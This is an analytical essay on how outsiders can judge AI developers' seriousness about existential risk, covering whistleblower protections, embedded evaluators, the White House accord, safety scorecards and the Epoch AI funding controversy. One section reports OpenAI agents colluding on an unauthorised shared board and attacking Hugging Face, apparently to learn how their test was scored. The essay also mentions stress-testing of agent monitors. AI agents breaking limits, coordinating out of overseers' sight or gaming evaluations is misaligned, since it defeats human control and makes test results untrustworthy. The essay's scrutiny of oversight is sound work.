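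Retaliation is hard to prove even when a policy forbids it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said his concerns were not the reason he left. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without the personnel records, so a good policy would let an independent person examine them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the complaint.

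The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who discovered that managers had hidden a test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly requires a suspected breach of a rule. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they also require the whistleblower to suspect a breach.

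A company can undermine a good whistleblowing policy by how it treats people who leave. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's written policy was reasonable but that Meta undercut it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2025, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir. The book was not about AI extinction, but an AI researcher at Meta considering speaking out would probably pay more attention to that order than to the policy.

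A serious company should have less to lose from permitting criticism than an indifferent one, because its former employees will have less to reveal. A company could make its permission more credible by releasing all its former staff from non-disparagement agreements in a public document it can't withdraw.

Even an employee who is free to speak may have little to report. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 saying that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because his warning was about what people believe. Outsiders would learn more from a claim that an inspector could check, such as the date a named test failed.

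### Testing the model and reviewing the report

The depth of outside inspection varies. Inspectors may test a finished model, review the company's own case that the model is safe, or work inside the company with ongoing access. At every level, outsiders should ask who pays the inspectors, who chooses them, what they can see and who decides what they publish.

METR, then called ARC Evals, began by testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their release. It warned that to judge GPT-4 reliably, it would need to test the final version and train the model further itself to bring out hidden abilities. Many people then assumed that METR had a continuing right to inspect the labs' models. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from AI Lab Watch, METR seemed to have had no special access since those two tests. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*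 quotes METR as saying that its work with the companies had been informal, and that they had given it some non-public access and free computing credits.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that external evaluators still often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model. They add that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. A company could therefore give an evaluator a few days with a restricted version of a model and truthfully announce that outsiders had tested the model.

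An inspector gets more evidence by reviewing the company's own risk report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided the unredacted text and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also answered written questions, and METR interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

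Readers of the public report couldn't tell whether the missing passages supported its conclusions. But a reviewer who starts with the company's argument may never learn of a danger the company left out, and the people who ran the 2025 review conceded that a developer could probably have gamed it.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Outsiders were able to examine OpenAI more closely after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On the same day, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own investigation.

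The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators judged that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI could describe the attack in its own report, but it could not give readers an independent opinion on why the agents behaved as they did, because a company has an interest in how people explain its accidents. For existential risk, that explanation matters more than the damage to Hugging Face, since hundreds of agents cooperating without permission would be much harder to control than one that malfunctions.

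But the inquiry was small. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. To read 70,000 items in that time, each of the three would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.

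Their report is therefore good evidence of the problems it describes, but poor evidence that there were no others. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in and publishing alongside them, although the attack was already public and the company needed outsiders to vouch for its account. It also let outsiders return. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI would have had little reason to allow this if it only wanted reassurance.

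### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators who would have "employee-like access". Evaluators embedded in a company can see how it trained a model and how staff use the model before release, which nobody can learn from the finished product.

Anthropic kept its promise a month later. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to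 remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thought the removal was justified.

METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. A company with such tiers could get credit for the freedom it gives its top evaluator even if most of the others had much less, so outsiders should ask which tier produced a given finding.

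Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for a government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

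Krell is right about the scale of the task. If one in a thousand records of an internal model's work shows serious misbehaviour, inspectors who read 500 records at random would have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing an example. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A small team can do better by asking staff where to look, which is why access to staff is so valuable.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose four organisations:

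- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the safeguards meant to control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage in which a model learns by trial and error).
- Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own safety tests are good enough.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the programme also has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

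Apollo has a team of six for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

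The rule about staff also closes off a useful channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who distrusts her managers might tell an on-site inspector what she knows, but not if the inspector has to inform the company first.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A fair reason for this is that an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. Apollo may tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

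Apollo's right to describe the limits of its inspection is the best part of its agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Readers who know what an inspector couldn't see can discount the conclusions accordingly.

Mowshowitz considers the programme valuable and notes that OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Altman promised employee-like access, and few employees have to work from a list of approved colleagues. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to a looser agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's promise. For now, it is fair to record the promise as "not yet kept", because OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase.

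Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This later work may be the most useful, because seriousness depends on whether the risk changes such decisions, and very few other inspections examine them directly.

| Kind of inspection | Who pays | Who picks the inspector | What the inspector sees | Who controls publication |
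|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early tests of finished models | METR's donors, with free computing credits from the companies | The company | A model, sometimes not the final version | Depended on informal arrangements |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR's donors | Anthropic | The unredacted report, an internal critique, and answers from staff | METR, with redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic provides offices and computers, but requires evaluators to be financially independent of it | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk teams see | METR, with redactions in narrow categories |
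| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | OpenAI | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can have supporting evidence removed |

In every row, the company picks the inspector.

### The accord and the audit laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord specifies no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also creates no common auditor or single testing method.

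At first it had no deadlines either. The White House set some after meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies are due to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
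| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place, and had a board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the committee meeting on time. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor by the end of December, but they will learn little from that alone. A company could hire a firm that has never tested an AI model, give it a narrow task, keep its report private and still meet the deadline. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the commitments go little further than what frontier companies had already promised. Signing therefore committed Anthropic and OpenAI to almost nothing new. Meta had promised less, so outsiders will learn more about it if it now lets an inspector in.

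State laws could make inspection harder to avoid. California passed a law on audit standards in September, The News International reports, and Illinois also has an audit law. California's planned registry of auditors addresses the problem of unqualified firms, but a registry alone would still let a company choose the most lenient auditor listed.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. OpenAI could end a voluntary inspection programme, but it couldn't opt out of one required by law, so its support for the Act is better evidence that it takes existential risk seriously than a voluntary programme would be.

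The companies are also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in an essay published in July, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That authority can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version without those powers could only write guidelines. An AI standards body might also face a legal challenge, since a lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

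California sued OpenAI without waiting for any of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Disputes in such a case could take years, but a court can order a company to hand over documents that no embedded evaluator has permission to read.

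### Why inspectors might be gentle

An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Evaluators need access to do their work and to attract staff and donors, so even one that takes no money from the company has a reason to soften its findings. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company later or sell it something. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but he still thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

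A clean report is less informative when it comes from an inspector that is reluctant to report flaws. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has a serious hidden flaw, and that a careful inspector would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time. If the inspector publishes everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 29 per cent. If it would keep quiet about half the flaws it found, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 41 per cent. When a reluctant inspector does report a flaw, the report is especially believable.

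There is some evidence that evaluators are less timid than this argument implies. NPR reports that METR's November review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, explains that some Trump administration officials suspected evaluators of the opposite fault because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. But an evaluator that favours a slowdown could still be reluctant to offend the one lab that gives it access.

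Other industries have tried to make inspectors less dependent on the companies they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Smoke is far easier to measure than whether an AI would deceive its makers, but inspectors chosen and paid by an AI company have the same incentive to please their client.

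Labs could copy most of this by paying into a fund controlled by a regulator or a court-appointed trustee, who would also assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations have the necessary skills, so a guaranteed term of two or three years might be a better start. An evaluator has less to fear from publishing bad news if the company can't dismiss it during that term. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International.

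Elon Musk has suggested that rival labs test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they might exaggerate them, and labs won't show competitors their training methods. Rivals could test the finished models while someone else inspects the company's internal practices.

OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible when publication would help a hacker, but a company could use it to keep an embarrassing result quiet until after a launch. To prevent that, inspectors need a fixed limit, such as the 90 days that security researchers often allow.

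None of these remedies requires a company to act on what an inspector finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what inspectors find. A lab could adopt the last of these now by promising not to widen a model's use, inside or outside the company, while an evaluator's serious finding remains unresolved.

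## Scorecards that combine the evidence into a grade

Few donors, journalists or job applicants have time to read every company's safety framework, inspection reports and charter. Several groups have read them and published scores. Scores are easy to quote and compare, but they depend on what the scorers chose to count and how much weight they gave each item.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index comes out about twice a year, but the institute still listed the July edition on its website in early December.

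The Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

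| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences between these scores mean very little. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by about 0.02. One expert could have given OpenAI a C+ by changing a single C to a B in one domain, which would have raised its overall score by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024, even if all seven experts had graded that domain.

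The grades are also out of date. The experts received their evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and before either company announced a delay in the autumn.

### What the reviewers wanted on existential safety

All nine companies did badly on existential safety. The Institute wrote in its summary that no company exceeded a C-, but the highest mark in its table is a D+. The domain has four indicators: the company's published strategy, its monitoring of models that its own staff use, its research on extreme risks, and its support for outside safety researchers.

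The strategy indicator is very demanding. The Future of Life Institute expects a company to have a detailed plan that is highly likely to keep AI under human control, and a procedure for handling signs that a model is working against its developers. The company should say what would make it halt development. It should be able to defend itself against hackers working for a well-resourced state before it builds anything critically dangerous, and explain how it would prevent insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power. To get an A, the company would also need quantitative safeguards.

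None of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control, and the Institute found no explicit strategy from any of them for keeping AGI under control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the rest only because they had done more research and helped outside researchers more. Since 2023, Anthropic had published 46 relevant pieces of research, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, compared with nine from Meta and four from Alibaba. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, on the grounds that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

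These grades measure competence at least as much as seriousness. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, so a company could make existential risk its main concern and still be unable to write a plan that earns an A. The number of research papers is also weak evidence, because it favours companies with large research departments, and papers help with recruitment whether or not the executives worry about extinction. But outsiders can infer from a D+ that the company is going ahead without a plan the reviewers find credible, and can reasonably ask why.

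### What the average hides

Anthropic's overall grade is much better than its grade for existential safety because existential safety counts for only one sixth of the total. Its other grades were a C+ for risk assessment, a B- for current harms, a B- for its safety framework, a B for governance and a B+ for sharing information. As numbers, the six grades average

$$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3 + 1.3}{6} = 2.55.$$

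The published score of 2.66 is a little higher because the letters are rounded. The five other domains average 2.8, so if existential safety had a weight of $w$, Anthropic's score would be

$$1.3w + 2.8(1 - w) = 2.8 - 1.5w.$$

If existential safety counted for half, the score would fall to 2.05. The table shows the same calculation for the three leading companies, using their rounded grades.

| Company | Existential safety counts for one sixth | It counts for half | Nothing else counts |
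|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks and then disappears as the weight on existential safety rises. Under the actual weights, Anthropic would still have come first with a C+ even if every reviewer had given it zero for existential safety, because its score would have dropped by less than 0.3.

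The other domains have some bearing on extinction. Risk assessment, for example, includes tests for dangerous capabilities. But companies also earn credit in the index for watermarking what their models produce and for protecting users' privacy, which a company indifferent to extinction might do just as readily. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has delayed a model or given up revenue because of existential risk, which would be much better evidence of seriousness.

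Anthropic's grades also rose over the period in which it withdrew its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64 overall in July 2025, with a C for its safety framework and a D for existential safety. A year later it scored 2.66, with a B- and a D+. The reviewers considered the leading companies' retreats from such promises the most troubling development. Anthropic had since added reporting duties, and the panel had at least one new member, so the higher grades may be defensible. But a donor who followed only the grades would not have known that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

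### Three other scorecards

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0 per cent means the framework doesn't mention a principle and 100 per cent means the company has carried it out in an exemplary way. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did badly despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments.

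A later assessment using this approach, revised in March 2026, produced scores from 34 per cent for Anthropic down to 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. By copying the best practice already in use among its peers on each criterion, a company could have scored 51 per cent, well above any actual score but still only about half the maximum. SaferAI still maintains its ratings, and the Future of Life Institute gives July 2026 as the latest update.

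SaferAI uses fixed weights, so its scores are easier to check than the Future of Life Institute's, but fixed weights can also produce odd results. The Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is a score sheet of this kind. xAI received 57 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it would accept, while Anthropic received 7 per cent. xAI had put some numbers in its framework, although the Institute later judged xAI's thresholds non-binding.

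The companion sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), is more useful here because it includes marks for open-ended searches for dangers that nobody has predicted. OpenAI got 3 per cent and the other four companies got zero. A company worried about extinction would want to run such searches, since a superintelligence might be dangerous in ways that no existing test covers.

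AI Lab Watch came closer to measuring seriousness about extinction. Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the website, scored companies on what he thought they should be doing, whether or not they had promised to do it. One category was planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety isn't easy. In July 2025 Google DeepMind led this category with 26 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 14 and Microsoft with 1. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored zero. The order at the top is the reverse of the Institute's, which suggests that rankings depend a good deal on the question chosen. As of July 2026, the site had not been updated since 15 September 2025, five months before Anthropic replaced its pause commitment.

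Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on whether they have published each of 100 pieces of information, on matters such as their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Editions came out in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM came first with 95 and xAI was among the lowest with 14. IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful models, so its high score shows that transparency scores have little to do with extinction risk.

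### How far to trust the graders

Everyone who grades these companies relies heavily on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it can't verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and may be unable to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Z.ai, for instance, said in its survey answers that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but hadn't published it. The reviewers had no way to judge that strategy, and Z.ai got an F. Future editions could draw on the findings of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the grades of the other seven companies would still depend partly on what those companies say about themselves.

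Safety culture is even harder to score than safety practices. The Institute bases its indicator of whether employees feel able to raise concerns partly on past incidents. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Public documents can't show which reviewers interpreted the lack of reports correctly.

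The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with, but it hides how much they disagree. A company gets a D+ if two reviewers both give it a D+, or if one gives it an F and the other a B-. In the second case, one reviewer thinks the company has a strong strategy and the other thinks it has none. The Institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without saying who gave which.

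The Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of its ten indicators for sharing information reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, which it organised. Rewarding companies for cooperating or agreeing with the Institute is a small flaw, because these two indicators would make up about 3 per cent of the overall score if reviewers weighted all ten equally. Elon Musk supported the Institute in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but this has not obviously helped his company xAI, which got an F.

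Mistral made a more substantial objection after coming last. It told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, even though customers can build in the controls they need and outsiders can scrutinise the models. Some of the indicators suit closed models better, since a company can hardly prevent people from removing the safeguards on a model they have downloaded. But a company with open models can publish a safety framework as easily as anyone else, and arguably has a greater need for one because it can't recall a dangerous model after release.

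NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, as saying it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. Companies that dislike their grades have usually not disputed them in detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about the December 2025 edition and reported that Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety as its models improved, while xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies".

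### Writing to the rubric

A company that wants a better grade can study the scoring scheme and write whatever earns points. The Future of Life Institute makes this easier by listing changes each company could make to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some would require a real sacrifice, such as Anthropic restoring its promise to pause. But a company could publish a whistleblowing policy or add a number to a threshold within weeks, without changing any decision about a model.

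Fixed weights let a company calculate what a few sentences are worth. In the 2025 score sheets, setting a risk tolerance counts for 35 per cent of risk analysis, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total. A company that raised its mark for risk tolerance from Anthropic's 7 per cent to xAI's 57 would therefore gain

$$0.25 \times 0.35 \times 50 \approx 4.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

That is more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings that month. The Institute's reviewers choose their own weights, so they can ignore a number they think is for show, but a company that disagrees with its grade has no formula to check.

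A company can also earn credit for describing its policy in more detail while weakening its commitments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and the Institute praised its new framework for describing risks more fully. That framework also replaced an instruction to stop at the most dangerous level with one to continue developing the model with safeguards. There is no reason to think Meta did this to improve its grade, but a company that wanted to look more serious while committing to less could do the same.

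Scorers could make it harder to write to the rubric by keeping a few indicators secret until they have collected the evidence, and changing them each time, though this would make editions somewhat harder to compare. They could also reduce the credit for anything the law already requires. The Institute shows its reviewers the relevant laws but lets them decide how to take those laws into account. Writing to the rubric can still do some good. A published whistleblowing policy helps an employee with a safety concern, even if the company published it only to improve its grade.

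### Whether grades change what companies do

Tegmark says the companies have begun to take the index seriously. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now answered it, after almost no interest at first. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Tegmark also said Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy.

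Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and neither example involves a decision about a dangerous model. Participation in the survey has also stopped growing. Cumming announced five participants in December 2025, and there were still five in July 2026, after Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

The index more plausibly influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy, and Anthropic had followed by July 2026. But California's SB 53 took effect in the same period, so Anthropic may have been responding to the law, to the index or to its own employees.

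The Institute could partly separate these influences by tracking some practices without grading them or telling the companies. If companies improved much faster on the graded practices than on the ungraded ones, the index would probably be part of the reason. An inspector would still have to find out whether the companies had changed their decisions or only their documents.

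## Applying the tests to non-profits, evaluators and funders

Most of the tests so far depend on things only an AI company has. A non-profit that studies AI risk has no frontier model to delay and no safety framework to weaken, and California's SB 53 doesn't apply to it. American charities must file yearly accounts that show income and top salaries, but not whether they would want a dangerous project stopped.

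Non-profits answer mainly to their donors, who can question them, judge the answers and stop giving. That makes donors a forum in Bovens's sense, but a poorly informed one, because they can't see whether their money reduced the risk of extinction.

These groups can also increase the risk without building anything. For example, a critic complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and general software engineering, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings and kept most of the rest. Defenders of such listings reply that a lab is safer when some of its staff worry about the risk, but this argument is stronger for safety researchers than for IT support staff.

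### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, is a well-documented case because it has published so much about itself. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that the four earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI, and that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

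Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back so that it could test models independently. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

Critics worried that OpenAI could train its models on the answers, which would make the scores meaningless. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied under the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. One commenter told him to get that in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help, because nobody could check it and companies often train on test data without noticing.

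OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems. With the questions and answers, it could test many small experimental models and keep whatever changes raised the score, which would let it improve faster than if it had to send each finished model to Epoch and learn one score at a time. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system, and might have refused to help OpenAI speed up its work. One defender of the benchmark thought that informing the world about AI's progress still justified some acceleration, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to hide the arrangement.

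Epoch's explanations didn't quite match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing both who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if only OpenAI's name was secret, but then Epoch could have told every contributor the most important fact, that the sponsor was an AI company, and it told only some. Besiroglu also described the held-back problems as an existing safeguard, while Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing them.

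Epoch's later conduct was better. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released and reported a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI's earlier test used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the difference between the scores doesn't show that the first was false. But if Epoch had only wanted to please OpenAI, its client, it could have withheld its result.

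### Mechanize and the director's views

Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu left that same month to lead Mechanize, a start-up whose aim he described as the "full automation of all work". Two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded it with him. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, so the founders' experience at Epoch was directly useful.

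Donors who had paid for that experience in order to reduce risk had reason to feel cheated. But no employer can control what its staff do next, and the founders didn't hide their view that the case for AI risk is weak and that faster growth would do enormous good. One critic repeated a rumour that they had started related work while still at Epoch, but conceded that the claim was too strong to state as fact. The departures are better evidence of whom Epoch hired than of what it did with its money. Besiroglu had promised in January that Epoch would be more open, and his departure meant he could no longer carry that out.

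Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed, and in 2025 he published a summary of his beliefs about AI. He gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be bad for humans overall. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he was concerned about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence to machines. He still supported faster development "so we can benefit earlier from it", and mentioned older relatives whose health might depend on whether the benefits came in 10 years or 20. He would not put his family and the current generation at risk for "a small decrease of the chances of AI going extremely badly", though he added that the decision shouldn't be his alone.

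How small a decrease he meant matters a great deal. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that someone counts only people alive now, and believes that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths. A year's delay would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

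Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. A person with Sevilla's stated priorities could therefore support a pause that cut the risk by five percentage points and oppose one that cut it by a tenth of a point. A donor would learn more by asking Sevilla for the smallest reduction that would justify a pause than by asking whether he cares about the risk.

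### Does Epoch care about existential risk?

Some people who argued about Sevilla's statement in 2025 took it to mean that reducing existential risk is not what drives Epoch. On their reading, Sevilla, its director, thinks the work is good for other reasons and would carry on even if it raised the risk slightly. They also said outsiders should assume nobody is working to reduce existential risk unless they say so.

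On the other reading, Sevilla cares about the risk but disagrees with his critics about how to reduce it. A 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome is a substantial worry, and a gradual loss of influence to machines would count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and drastic enough. His defenders argued that a well-informed public makes disaster less likely, and that people may value several things at once. A third group thought both sides were looking for a more specific motive than Epoch has. Epoch may just believe that better information about an important technology is useful, much as someone might give cash to poor families without a particular use in mind.

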